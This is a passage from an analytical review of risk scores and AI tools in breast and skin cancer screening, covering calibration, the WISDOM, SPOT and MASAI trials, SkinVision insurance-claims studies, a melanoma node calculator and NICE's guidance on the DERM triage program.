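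The rule is more drastic when the clinic knows only the average error, because a small average can hide very large errors for a few patients. GLHF-Net, the skin lesion network, had an average calibration error of 15 points. A dermatologist with a 10% threshold who followed the rule would remove almost every lesion, even though the network was known to overestimate risk. Ignoring the direction of an error can cause a lot of over-treatment, and recalibration would make better use of the same information.

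Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, using a model that predicted death within six months. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and at some thresholds it did worse than a blanket policy. Adjusting the thresholds for an average error of 20 points effectively removed that harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, adjusting for an error that large greatly reduced net benefit, and thresholds based on the maximum error often made decisions worse. Some comparisons also averaged results over every threshold from 0% to 100%, but most of the cancer decisions discussed here have thresholds below 20%, so the gains might not apply to them.

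## Randomised trials of care guided by risk scores

Recalibration and better thresholds improve decisions in theory, but whether patients benefit also depends on what they and their doctors do with the result. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to care guided by a score or to usual care, so any later difference in biopsies or advanced cancers comes from the care or from luck. But a trial tests the score, the threshold and the action together. A badly calibrated score can therefore look safe if hardly anyone follows it, while too low a threshold can make a well-calibrated score look harmful.

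Three large trials reported results between November 2025 and January 2026. WISDOM used predicted risk to schedule breast screening, SPOT offered people a skin cancer app, and MASAI used an AI score to decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram.

### WISDOM

The WISDOM trial randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on their risk. The table shows the four risk categories, with yearly rates of biopsy and invasive cancer from Esserman and colleagues.

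| Category and main criterion | Advice | Share of women | Biopsies per 100,000 | Invasive cancers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest: five-year risk of 6% or more, or a high-risk gene variant | Mammogram and MRI, alternating every six months | 2% | 6,647 | 1,279 |
| Elevated: top 2.5% of risk for their age | Mammogram every year | 8% | 3,207 | 428 |
| Average | Mammogram every two years | 63% | 1,173 | 233 |
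| Lowest: in their forties with a risk under 1.3% | No mammogram yet | 27% | 981 | 169 |

The elevated category included more than 2.5% of the women because they could also qualify in other ways, such as having extremely dense breasts before the age of 50, according to medwireNews' *Risk-based breast cancer screening noninferior to annual mammograms*.

The main safety measure was the rate of cancers at stage IIB or higher, which are mostly tumours over 5 cm, or over 2 cm with spread to nearby lymph nodes. After a median of 5.1 years, there were 21 of these cancers in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group. The adjusted rates were 30.0 and 48.0 per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one woman followed for one year), a difference of −18.0 (95% confidence interval −40.2 to 4.1).

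This made risk-based screening "noninferior", meaning that the trial ruled out an increase in advanced cancers bigger than a margin set in advance. The generous margin allowed up to 50 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 person-years, which would have more than doubled the annual group's rate. The result was much better than required, since the interval excludes an increase of more than about 4.

The trial does not establish that risk-based screening prevents advanced cancers, because the interval includes no difference. *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025), the university's announcement, nevertheless says that it "can lower the chance of more advanced cancers". The Society of Breast Imaging, a professional body that recommends yearly mammograms from the age of 40, attributes the ten fewer advanced cancers in the risk-based group to that group's extra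 MRI scans. That seems unlikely, because there were only about 300 extra scans. Even if all of them had been in the highest risk category, where 1.3% of women developed invasive cancer each year, they would have coincided with only about four cancers, so chance is a simpler explanation.

Chance could also explain why no woman in the highest category had an advanced cancer. That category probably had about 19 invasive cancers. In the annual group, 15% of invasive cancers were advanced. At that rate, 19 cancers would include about three advanced ones on average, and none about one time in 20.

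The trial did not achieve its other main aim, which was to reduce biopsies. The risk-based group had 1,029 biopsies and the annual group had 943, a difference of 98.7 per 100,000 person-years (95% CI −17.9 to 215.3). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 25% difference, and the interval excludes a reduction of more than about 1.5%. Differences in reporting might explain some of the apparent increase, because women reported their own biopsies and 76% of the risk-based group started at least one follow-up survey, compared with 68% of the annual group. But the risk-based group completed slightly fewer surveys per year.

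Women at higher risk had more biopsies, as intended. The top two risk categories contained a tenth of the women in the risk-based group but accounted for more than a quarter of its biopsies. Every category had between five and eight biopsies per invasive cancer, so the extra biopsies in the top two found cancer about as often as those elsewhere. The elevated category had the most biopsies per invasive cancer, at 7.5, and women in it also had more MRI scans than the trial recommended.

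### How little the two groups differed

Women in the annual group had an average of 0.47 mammograms a year, or about one every two years, and women in the risk-based group had 0.43. Both numbers are probably too low because some women never reported back, but leaving out everyone who never started a follow-up survey would widen the gap only to about 0.1.

The planned difference in screening between the groups was far larger. Fergus, Heise and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating breast cancer polygenic risk scores at scale in the WISDOM Study*, projected that the risk-based group would have one screen a year for every five women in their forties and one for every two older women. That averages about 0.39 screens per woman per year, compared with 1 in the annual group, a difference of about 0.6.

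Early in the trial, 45% to 60% of women followed their assigned schedule, and later only 20% to 30% did, depending on the year and the risk category. Women at average or low risk had more mammograms than the trial recommended, and women in the annual group had fewer. Esserman and colleagues point out that women also receive advice from doctors, public campaigns and letters urging them to come every year.

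Low adherence makes it harder to show that a new approach is better but easier to show that it is no worse, because groups that behave alike will have similar results. In the editorial published with the trial, Nancy Baxter and Kelly-Anne Phillips agreed that the trial increased confidence in the safety of risk-based screening. But medwireNews quotes them as saying that "the effectiveness remains uncertain" because of the low adherence. They also warned that the similar behaviour could mask a benefit or a harm. WISDOM is therefore good evidence that offering women this advice is safe, but the evidence that following it is safe is much weaker.

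The Society of Breast Imaging makes the same criticism more harshly, and adds that the trial enrolled 28,372 women instead of the planned 65,000. The researchers partly made up for this with longer follow-up. The society is wrong to object that the trial recorded only cancers at stage IIB or higher. Esserman and colleagues also report 57 cancers at stage IIA or higher in the risk-based group and 74 in the annual group. The total number of cancers was almost the same in both groups (260 and 263).

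The trial also leaves unclear what the score itself contributed. Ebell (2026), in *Risk-Based Mammography*, observes that most women in the risk-based group were assigned a mammogram every two years from the age of 50, which is close to what many guidelines already recommend for everyone. By the published counts, the score led to a different schedule for only about 15% of the group, mainly women in the top two risk categories and 710 women in their forties at average risk. The trial mostly compares less screening with more, because it had no third group screened every two years from 50 without a risk score. Such a group would have shown whether the questionnaires and gene sequencing improved on an age rule.

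### The women told to wait

An underestimate could do the most harm to women in their forties with a predicted risk under 1.3%, because they were advised to have no mammograms for the time being. This advice applied to 3,694 women, or 71% of those in their forties in the risk-based group.

Their observed rate of invasive cancer was 169 per 100,000 a year, or about 0.8% over five years. That is well below the 1.3% threshold, so on average these women seem to have been correctly placed below it. Having fewer mammograms could have left some cancers undetected, but many of the women had mammograms anyway, so the true rate is unlikely to be much higher.

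The trial was much too small to show whether waiting led to later diagnoses. If 15% of invasive cancers in women advised to wait were advanced, as in the annual group, their rate of advanced cancer would be about 25 per 100,000 person-years, or about five cases during the whole trial. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 20,000 women in each group for five years, all following the advice.

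The overall result also leaves open whether waiting harmed these women. If waiting had doubled their rate of advanced cancer from 25 to 50, the overall rate would have risen by less than 7, because they were about a quarter of the group. Fewer advanced cancers in the other categories, through chance or better care, could have hidden that increase.

A fair comparison would also need similar women in the annual group. Randomisation took age and the BCSC clinical risk score into account, so researchers could compare women in their forties with low clinical scores in both groups. But only the risk-based group had genetic tests. Unless researchers later test the annual group's DNA, they cannot identify which women in that group would have been advised to wait based on the full score.

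Adding the polygenic score changed this advice for 14% of all women in their forties and 10% of all those aged 50 to 74. Fergus and colleagues looked at 4,466 women in their forties who would have been advised to wait on the clinical model alone, including some who had chosen risk-based screening outside the randomised trial. Adding the polygenic score moved 491 of them (11%) to immediate screening. Only 34 of the 491 would have reached the threshold within the next two years on their clinical score. The trial cannot show whether these changes helped, because every woman in the risk-based group was offered the whole package, including the polygenic score.

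### Calibration in WISDOM

Fergus and colleagues planned to assess the score's calibration by race once the trial's outcomes were available. No such analysis seems to have appeared yet, but the published averages allow a rough check.

In *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening*, Fiscalini, Blum and colleagues (2026) report an average predicted five-year risk at enrolment of 1.57% in the risk-based group, where the prediction included the polygenic score, and 1.60% in the annual group, where it came from the clinical model alone. Each group had 204 invasive cancers, which corresponds to a five-year risk of about 1.4%, so the ratio of expected to observed cancers (E/O) was about 1.15 in both groups. With both groups combined, the range allowing for chance is about 1.05 to 1.27.

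This suggests a mild overestimate, and unreported cancers could account for part of it. In a check at the University of California centres, women's own reports identified 95% of cancers. If the remaining error were the same for everyone, its effect would be small. A woman with a predicted risk of 1.3% would have a true risk of about 1.1% to 1.2%, and she would start mammograms a little sooner than the threshold was meant to allow.

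An overall ratio is weak evidence about calibration in the highest category, where an overestimate would lead to the most scans and biopsies. Women in that category had invasive cancers at a rate equivalent to about 6% over five years, which is the minimum predicted risk for entering it on the score alone. Their average predicted risk should have been higher than that minimum, so the score may have overestimated their risk. However, about 19 cancers are too few to be sure, and the category also included women who qualified because of a gene variant.

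Some of the trial's procedures deliberately pushed women towards more screening. Fiscalini and colleagues explain that the trial assigned women in their forties who had never had a mammogram to the highest breast density category until their density was measured. A review board also reviewed the cases of women close to a threshold and could move them to a more frequent schedule. These precautions made an underestimate of risk less likely to delay a woman's screening, but a clinic that used the score alone would not have the same protection.

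### MyPeBS and the problem of refusal

The European trial MyPeBS could provide the stronger contrast that WISDOM lacked, because it is running within organised screening programmes in six countries. It had enrolled 53,143 women when recruitment ended in August 2023, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

MyPeBS has not yet reported its main results. Fiscalini and colleagues expect them in early 2027, but the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2018) lists August 2027 as the completion date for data on the main outcome. That outcome is the rate of cancers at stage 2 or higher, again tested for noninferiority.

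Another trial focuses on adherence. Its primary outcome, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023), is the share of low-risk women who reject less intensive screening. If many refuse, correcting an overestimated risk will not reduce their scans by much. Women have every reason to accept more screening when told their risk is high, but may prefer to keep their mammograms when told it is low.

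### SPOT

The SPOT trial tested a risk score that people use at home. It randomly assigned members of a Dutch health insurer in and around Rotterdam, in a 3:2 ratio, to free use of the SkinVision app or to usual care. According to MDedge, the app rates the risk of a skin lesion from a photograph as low, medium or high, and a team of dermatologists is available for support. The results come from a November 2025 preprint, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, which does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet.

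The researchers compared the insurance claims of all 19,009 participants after 12 months, whether or not they had used the app.

| Outcome | Offered the app | Usual care | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for skin cancer or precancer | 2.7% | 2.3% | 0.4 points (−0.07 to 0.85) |
| Claims for benign lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.3 points (0.7 to 1.7) |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 | €16 |

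People offered the app also had more surgery. The increase in care for benign lesions is clear, while the increase in cancers and precancers could be due to chance.

If both increases are real, the app led to about three additional people with benign claims for each additional person with a cancer or precancer. That is better than the nine-to-one ratio accepted under a 10% biopsy threshold, but the comparison overstates the app's benefit. Many precancers never become cancer, so finding one is worth much less than finding a melanoma. The cancers may also include slow-growing ones that a doctor would have found later without harm. If the true increase in cancers was zero, which the interval allows, all the additional care for benign lesions was wasted.

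The ratio would probably be worse in the general population. The Hospitalist reports that the trial began with roughly 226,000 insured adults, so about 8% took part. Claims for cancer and precancer were 2.8 times as common among participants as among people who did not respond. If the app caused as many false alarms among non-respondents but found cancers in proportion to their lower rate, there would be about eight additional benign claims per cancer or precancer instead of three. The preprint suggests that offering the app to people at higher risk might give a better balance.

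The preprint describes a trade-off between detecting more skin cancer and "unnecessary care due to overdiagnosis". But care for benign lesions results from false positives. Any overdiagnosis would be among the additional cancers and precancers, which the preprint counts as the app's benefit.

SPOT cannot show that miscalibration caused the additional care. The app gives categories instead of probabilities, so there is no predicted risk to compare with the observed risk. Deliberately cautious cut-offs or poor ranking of lesions could also explain the additional care. The app's specificity ranged from 27% to 83% in four earlier studies that compared it with laboratory diagnoses. Being offered an app might also have led people to examine their skin and worry about moles they would otherwise have ignored. An earlier study of insurance claims found a similar pattern among people who chose to use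 the app.

The trial provides even less evidence about false reassurance. If the app rated a melanoma as low risk and the user put off seeing a doctor, the cancer might not lead to an insurance claim within 12 months, and the preprint's main results do not include how advanced the cancers were. The insurer and SkinVision funded the trial, though independent investigators designed it and the results hardly favour the product.

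### MASAI and rules based on rank

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to choose which mammograms need both. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women. For half of them, a program called Transpara scored the mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

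| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found more cancers and missed fewer, with no loss of specificity. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

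The effect on interval cancers is less certain than the article's title implies. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the 12% reduction was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes. The trial narrowly met its noninferiority margin, which was a 20% increase.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers in total. Because the groups were randomised, most of those 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later or never. Both kinds contribute to the measured gain in sensitivity, because they count as cancers that screening caught. If all 65 are left out, sensitivity in the AI group falls to about 77%. The European panel sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the additional cancers were small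 and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but overdiagnosed cancers would look the same. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, because if AI found cancers early, the next round should find fewer.

None of this depended on whether the scores were accurate probabilities. Transpara gives each mammogram a raw score, which a fixed table converts to a number from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the company set the table so that roughly 10% of mammograms receive each number. A score of 10 therefore means that a mammogram is among the most suspicious tenth, not that the chance of cancer is 10% or 100%.

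According to *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis*, the design also aims to put more than 85% of cancers in that top tenth. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, about 5 of those 6 would be among the 100 women with a score of 10, a risk of 5%, and 1 would be among the other 900, a risk of about 0.1%. A second reader is more useful for the first group, whatever score the program gives that group.

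Such a rule needs a good ranking and a stable distribution of scores. If 10% of mammograms score 10, radiologists do 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which is 45% fewer and almost exactly the reduction in MASAI. If a hospital then buys a new mammography machine whose images raise every raw score, so that 25% of women score 10, the ranking is unchanged but radiologists do 125 readings. If the new images instead lower the scores, so that only 2% of women score 10, most of the women who would previously have had two readers have one, and some of their cancers may be missed.

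MASAI used only one type of mammography machine, so it could not test for this problem. A hospital could check for it within weeks by counting how many mammograms receive each score. Checking the calibration of a five-year risk takes five years, because the hospital has to wait to learn who develops cancer.

A change in the cancer rate affects rules based on a risk threshold differently from rules based on rank. Suppose cancer becomes twice as common among women with similar mammograms. A previously calibrated probability would then be half the true risk, and a clinic with a fixed risk threshold would leave out women who should be above it. A rule based on rank would still select the same tenth of women, which keeps the workload constant, but someone would have to decide whether a tenth is still the right share. With twice as many cancers in every group, a second reader might now be worthwhile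 for the top fifth.

WISDOM used both risk thresholds and ranks. Its 6% and 1.3% thresholds required accurate probabilities, while its cutoff at the top 2.5% for each age required a correct ranking and a suitable reference population. Ranks suit a service with a fixed number of scans or readers, but a woman cannot use them, or Mirai's scores, to judge whether her own risk justifies a biopsy or preventive medication.

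### Which errors the trials could detect

The consequences of a wrong score differed greatly between the trials, and so did the chance of noticing them.

| Trial | If the score was too high | If the score was too low |
|---|---|---|
| WISDOM | Extra scans and biopsies. The trial counted biopsies but could not link them to wrong scores. | Delayed mammograms. The trial counted advanced cancers, but there were few and many women had mammograms anyway. |
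| SPOT | Visits and surgery for benign lesions. The trial detected a clear increase. | False reassurance. Twelve months of claims would probably not reveal it. |
| MASAI | A second reading and perhaps a needless recall. The trial found no increase in false positives. | One reader instead of two. The trial ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than about 18%. |

MASAI provides the best evidence on missed cancers, partly because its two groups received different care. A wrong score was also least dangerous in MASAI, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Its result provides little evidence about skipping mammograms altogether when a score is low, as WISDOM advised for women in their forties.

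To test calibration directly, researchers would have to randomise people to the original or recalibrated version of the same score, with the same threshold and follow-up. Most people would receive the same care with either version, so researchers could calculate both risks in advance and randomise only the people whom recalibration would move across the threshold. A trial that measured needless biopsies could then be much smaller. A trial that measured advanced cancers would still have to be very large, because people close to a low threshold seldom develop advanced cancer.

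## Observation of risk scores in routine use

Insurance claims and hospital records cover far more people than trials, which include only those who agreed to take part. They also show how patients and doctors use risk scores outside a supervised study. But in routine practice people choose whether to use a tool, and those who do are often already worried about a particular mole, so they would have had more tests than other people even without it. This can make a tool seem to cause more procedures, and find more cancers, than it does. Doctors also rarely biopsy a patient with a low score, so a cancer the tool missed may never be recorded as an error, which can make the tool seem safer than it is.

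### SkinVision users in the Netherlands

In 2019 a Dutch insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of SkinVision, the app that the SPOT trial later tested. Fewer than 1% of them had the app rate a photograph. In *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 of these users with those of 56,880 non-users. They matched each user to three non-users of the same sex and of similar age, social status, general health and history of skin cancer.

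| Outcome over 12 months | App users | Matched non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Claims for cancer or precancer | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Claims for moles and other benign lesions | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Claims for unrelated skin conditions | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Biopsies and excisions by family doctors, per 1,000 people | 75 | 34 |
| Average cost of skin care | €64.97 | €43.09 |

The researchers found that users had 32% more claims for cancer and precancer than non-users, and 3.7 times the odds of a claim for a benign lesion. For every 1,000 users, about 14 more people than expected had a claim for a cancer or precancer, and about 42 more had one for a benign lesion. This ratio of three extra people with benign claims to one with a cancer or precancer claim is similar to the ratio in SPOT.

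Users submitted an average of 3.4 photographs each. The app rated 24% of the photographs as high risk, but 37% of users had at least one high rating, because each harmless mole photographed is another chance of a false alarm. Dermatologists who checked the photographs lowered a third of the app's high ratings to low, but users had already seen the app's ratings.

Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimated a cost of €2,567 for each additional cancer or precancer found. That figure assumes the app led to these extra findings, which is doubtful.

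### How much self-selection could explain

The excess of benign claims was 4.2 percentage points in this study but only 1.3 points in the randomised SPOT trial. If everyone offered the app in SPOT had used it, the app's effect would be 1.3 points and self-selection would explain the other 2.9, or about 70% of the excess. But *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* counted everyone offered the app, whether or not they used it, so the effect on actual users was probably larger and the share explained by self-selection smaller.

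SPOT's control group gives a much lower estimate. These people volunteered but did not get the app, and 2.6% of them had claims for benign lesions, compared with 1.7% of the matched non-users in the earlier study. The difference of 0.9 percentage points is about a fifth of the excess. This estimate may be too low, because people who agree to join a trial are probably less worried than people who open an app to check a particular mole.

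The claims study suggests a figure in between. The app and the dermatologists gave 11,919 users only low ratings, and so no reason to see a doctor. Yet 3.5% of them had claims for benign lesions, compared with 1.7% of their matches. If these users were worried before they opened the app, and the other users were equally worried, self-selection explains 1.8 of the 4.2 points, or a little under half. The app's effect would then be 2.4 points, which agrees with SPOT if just over half of the people offered the app there used it. That seems plausible, though the two studies covered different insurers and years, and using the app may have made some people more worried.

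For cancers, self-selection could explain the whole excess. In a talk to Dutch doctors, *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen* (2025), SPOT's leader, Marlies Wakkee, reported that 7.1% of the people offered the app had a claim for a cancer or precancer, as did 6.6% of the control group. (The trial's published figures of 2.7% and 2.3% are for skin cancers alone.) Among the 207,090 people who had not responded to the invitation, the rate was 2.5%. So even without the app, volunteers were more than two and a half times as likely as non-responders to have such a claim.

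Part of that difference may be due to age, because nobody matched the volunteers to the non-responders. The trial may also have changed the control group's behaviour. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that Wakkee suspects some of the control group may have had worrying lesions checked because they knew the study was about the app's potential impact. But the excess in the 2023 study was only about 30%, so even a small part of this difference remaining after matching would be enough to produce it.

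Smak Gregoor and colleagues tried to check for such bias by comparing claims for unrelated conditions, such as varicose veins, and found little difference between the two groups. This suggests that the groups are similarly ready to see a dermatologist in general. It does not rule out self-selection, because someone worried about a mole has no reason to have more treatment for varicose veins.

Insurance claims are even less informative about missed cancers. Of the users who had only low ratings, 4.3% had a claim for a cancer or precancer, and they made up more than two-fifths of all users with such claims. That share does not measure how many cancers the app misses, because a claim identifies the person but not the lesion, and the cancer may have been somewhere the user never photographed. The matched non-users had a rate of 4.0%, so most of these claims were probably unrelated to the app.

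In a small pilot study in Dutch general practice, family doctors assessed 45 lesions, saw the app's rating and then assessed them again. They never changed a diagnosis, but they changed their plan for five patients. One doctor had planned at most to freeze a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth), but decided to cut it out after the app rated it high risk. Another replaced a referral to a dermatologist with a follow-up visit after a low rating. About half of the patients said they would not have seen the doctor if the app had given them a low rating. Their actual behaviour may differ, since app users with only low ratings had twice as many claims for benign lesions as matched controls. Wakkee's team is now studying what people actually do.

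### An Australian calculator before and after its release

Melanoma Institute Australia put its lymph node calculator online in August 2020. *Impact of an Online Risk Calculator for Sentinel Node Positivity* (Winder, Boyer and colleagues, 2024) compared 383 patients treated at the institute in the year to June 2019 with 467 treated in the year to July 2021. All had melanomas no more than 2 mm thick. The table shows how many had a sentinel lymph node biopsy.

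| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| T1a (under 0.8 mm, not ulcerated) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 17 of 198 (8.6%) |
| T1b (0.8 to 1 mm, or thinner but ulcerated) | 24 of 78 (31%) | 37 of 86 (43%) |
| T2a (over 1 mm, not ulcerated) | 74 of 111 (67%) | 90 of 164 (55%) |
| T2b (over 1 mm, ulcerated) | 11 of 17 (65%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| All patients | 29.0% | 34.5% |

The overall rise was not statistically significant, and more than half of it came from a change in the mix of patients. More of the later patients had T2a melanomas, so the later rate would have been about 32% even if surgeons had kept operating at each stage as often as before.

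The changes within stages suggest that surgeons paid less attention to thickness and more to predicted risk. In the later year, all 17 T1a patients who had the operation scored at least 5% on the calculator, and none of the 108 with lower scores had it. Taken alone, the T1a increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But Winder and colleagues accept that it could be, because a test of whether the change differed between stages found no clear difference. That test could easily have missed a difference, because only two T1a patients had the operation in the earlier year.

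Whether the additional operations were over-treatment depends on how many found melanoma. Two of the 17 did (11.8%), which is 7.5 negative operations for each positive one. At a 10% threshold, up to nine negative operations per positive one are acceptable, and at a 5% threshold, up to 19, so the operations were justified by either standard. But with so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 36%. The paper reports the rise in positive nodes as significant (p = 0.004), but this cannot be right, because it compares 2 of 17 with 0 of 2. Even if the true rate had been the same in both years, the two earlier operations would probably have found no melanoma.

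The rates are more reliable when all stages and both years are combined. Melanoma turned up in 12 of 129 operations (9%) on patients who scored between 5% and 10%, and in 29 of 121 (24%) on patients who scored higher. These rates give no sign that the calculator exaggerated risk, although surgeons may have chosen to operate on the patients who worried them most.

Surgeons need more than a correct risk estimate to decide whether a positive node is worth finding. Winder and colleagues cite evidence that early removal may improve survival when a melanoma 1.2 to 3.5 mm thick has spread to the node. T1a melanomas are thinner than that, so for these patients the operation mainly provides information for planning follow-up and drug treatment. A surgeon could reasonably want a higher risk threshold for operating on them.

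The larger change was in monitoring, in which patients have a scan to locate the sentinel node and then regular ultrasound checks instead of an operation. Among patients who did not have the operation, the share monitored rose from 19% to 37%. Among T1a patients with scores between 5% and 10%, the share who had either the operation or monitoring rose from 4 of 54 to 37 of 76. If the calculator overestimated risk in this group, the main result would be extra scans rather than extra surgery.

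The calculator may also have reduced under-treatment. Among T1b patients with scores above 10%, 12 of 16 had the operation in the later year, compared with 8 of 20 before. But a before-and-after study cannot separate the calculator's effect from that of other changes. Twice as many of the earlier patients had had a previous melanoma, and the later data came from surgeons' own records instead of the research database. The institute developed the calculator, so its surgeons probably trusted it more than other surgeons would.

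### Triage of urgent referrals in Britain

When a family doctor in Britain suspects skin cancer, the patient joins an urgent pathway meant to confirm or rule it out within 28 days. Only about 6% of these patients have cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Several hospitals use a program called DERM to reduce dermatologists' workload. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM assigns it a diagnosis. If the lesion resembles more than one type, DERM reports the most serious. A dermatologist reviews lesions that DERM labels as cancer or precancer. When DERM works on its own, patients with a benign result leave the urgent pathway with advice on when to seek help again.

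*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, has the largest set of results. All six authors work for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM. Between December 2023 and November 2025, DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, of which 90,236 had a recorded outcome. The target sensitivities in the table come from Skin Analytics' *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK*.

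| Cancer | Lesions | Target sensitivity | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 95% | 96.9% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 95% | 98.1% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 90% | 97.9% |

DERM exceeded its target for basal cell carcinoma by eight percentage points. A less cautious cut-off for this cancer, which grows slowly and seldom spreads, could still meet the target and send fewer harmless lesions for review.

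The negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared lesions that are truly free of cancer, was 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. These numbers sound almost perfect, but a high negative predictive value is easy to reach when cancer is rare. Of the 90,236 lesions, 2.1% were melanomas. Suppose a clinic cleared lesions by tossing a coin. It would clear 45,118 lesions, including about 945 melanomas:

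negative predictive value = (45,118 − 945)/45,118 = 97.9%

Clearing lesions by coin flip would miss half of the melanomas, yet nearly 98% of the cleared lesions would not be melanomas. DERM does far better, since about 1 in 1,000 of the lesions it clears is a melanoma, compared with 1 in 48 for the coin flip. The difference is much easier to see in the sensitivities, which are 97% for DERM and 50% for the coin flip.

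### Unnecessary biopsies and unchecked negatives

McLauchlan and colleagues conclude that using DERM could safely avoid nearly one in four unnecessary biopsies. DERM cleared 87% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign without a biopsy, but only 24% of those that a biopsy showed to be benign. It therefore flagged most of the benign lesions that dermatologists had also found suspicious enough to biopsy.

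Cancelling those biopsies might not be safe. The width of the published confidence interval implies that roughly 9,600 biopsied lesions were benign, so DERM cleared about 2,300 of them. The sensitivities imply that it also missed about 220 cancers. If it labelled all of those cancers benign, 8% or 9% of the biopsied lesions it cleared were cancerous, far more than the 0.5% implied by its negative predictive value of 99.5%. Cancelling these biopsies would have meant missing one cancer for about every ten needless biopsies avoided. That is close to break-even for a doctor who biopsies once the risk of cancer reaches 10%, and a clear loss for one who biopsies at 5%. However, about half of the missed cancers were basal cell carcinomas, and nearly 40 needless biopsies would have been avoided for each melanoma missed.

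The safety figures also depend on how doctors followed up patients with a benign result. A dermatologist reviewed every lesion in this dataset, including those DERM had cleared, which is a strength. But if the dermatologist saw no need for a biopsy, that opinion counted as the correct answer. A melanoma that looked harmless to both DERM and the dermatologist would therefore be recorded as correctly cleared. More than 26,000 lesions had no recorded outcome. If 1 in 500 of those was a melanoma that DERM had cleared, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma would fall from 97% to 94%.

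An earlier study at one London hospital shows what a review can catch. Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, compared DERM with dermatologists who assessed photographs of 789 lesions, including 67 cancers. Four of the ten authors worked for Skin Analytics. DERM labelled one of the eight melanomas as benign. The dermatologist also thought the lesion was probably harmless, a damaged cluster of blood vessels, but still referred the patient, who would have been sent home if DERM had been working alone.

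Marsden and colleagues calculated that following DERM would have avoided 124 of up to 299 biopsies. That is much more than one in four, but they had set DERM's cut-off to catch about 91% of cancers, to match dermatologists, whereas DERM now catches about 98%. The doctors did not see DERM's results, so they did not cancel any biopsies.

DermDx, a competing product, was tested in a similar way on 1,024 lesions in the British health service. DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026), a summary from the manufacturer, reports that it found 296 of 298 cancers and rated 27% of the lesions as low risk. Only 2 of the roughly 273 low-risk lesions were cancers, a negative predictive value of 99.3%. This is more impressive than it would be for DERM, because 29% of the lesions were cancers and rating lesions as low risk at random would have given a value of only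 71%.

The manufacturer calls DermDx's output a calibrated risk score, but it reports only sensitivity and AUC, not calibration. Even if the score was accurate for these lesions, the prevalence correction for image classifiers would reduce a 20% risk to about 4% in a group where only 6% of lesions are cancers.

The American evidence on DermaSensor, another AI device for detecting skin cancer, comes from a study done before it went on sale. Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* reports that the Mayo Clinic led the study, which enrolled more than 1,000 patients at 22 centres. The device detected 96% of 224 skin cancers, and the FDA cleared it in January 2024. This is good evidence that it misses few cancers under study conditions. But a device can reach 96% sensitivity by flagging almost everything, so needless referrals cannot be estimated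 from that figure alone. This kind of study also does not record how doctors respond to a result in ordinary practice.

### NICE's decision on DERM

In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), NICE called for more research before the health service used DERM. Within a year, in May 2025, it issued final guidance that allows hospitals to use the program for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. During that time, hospitals must monitor the program's accuracy, and a health professional must review the results of patients with black or brown skin. NICE updated its plan for collecting evidence in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged.

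The committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. It was less sure about false positives, because DERM's specificity varied widely between studies. In the London study, DERM's specificity at the cut-offs then in routine use was 73%, about the same as for dermatologists working from photographs. In another study it was 45%, compared with 77% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. Some staff told evaluators they feared DERM would label too many low-risk lesions as high risk and so increase biopsies, while others said DERM had reduced biopsies. NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group that evaluated DERM in use, found it accurate and safe but had little data on anxiety or on the effects of missed cancers.

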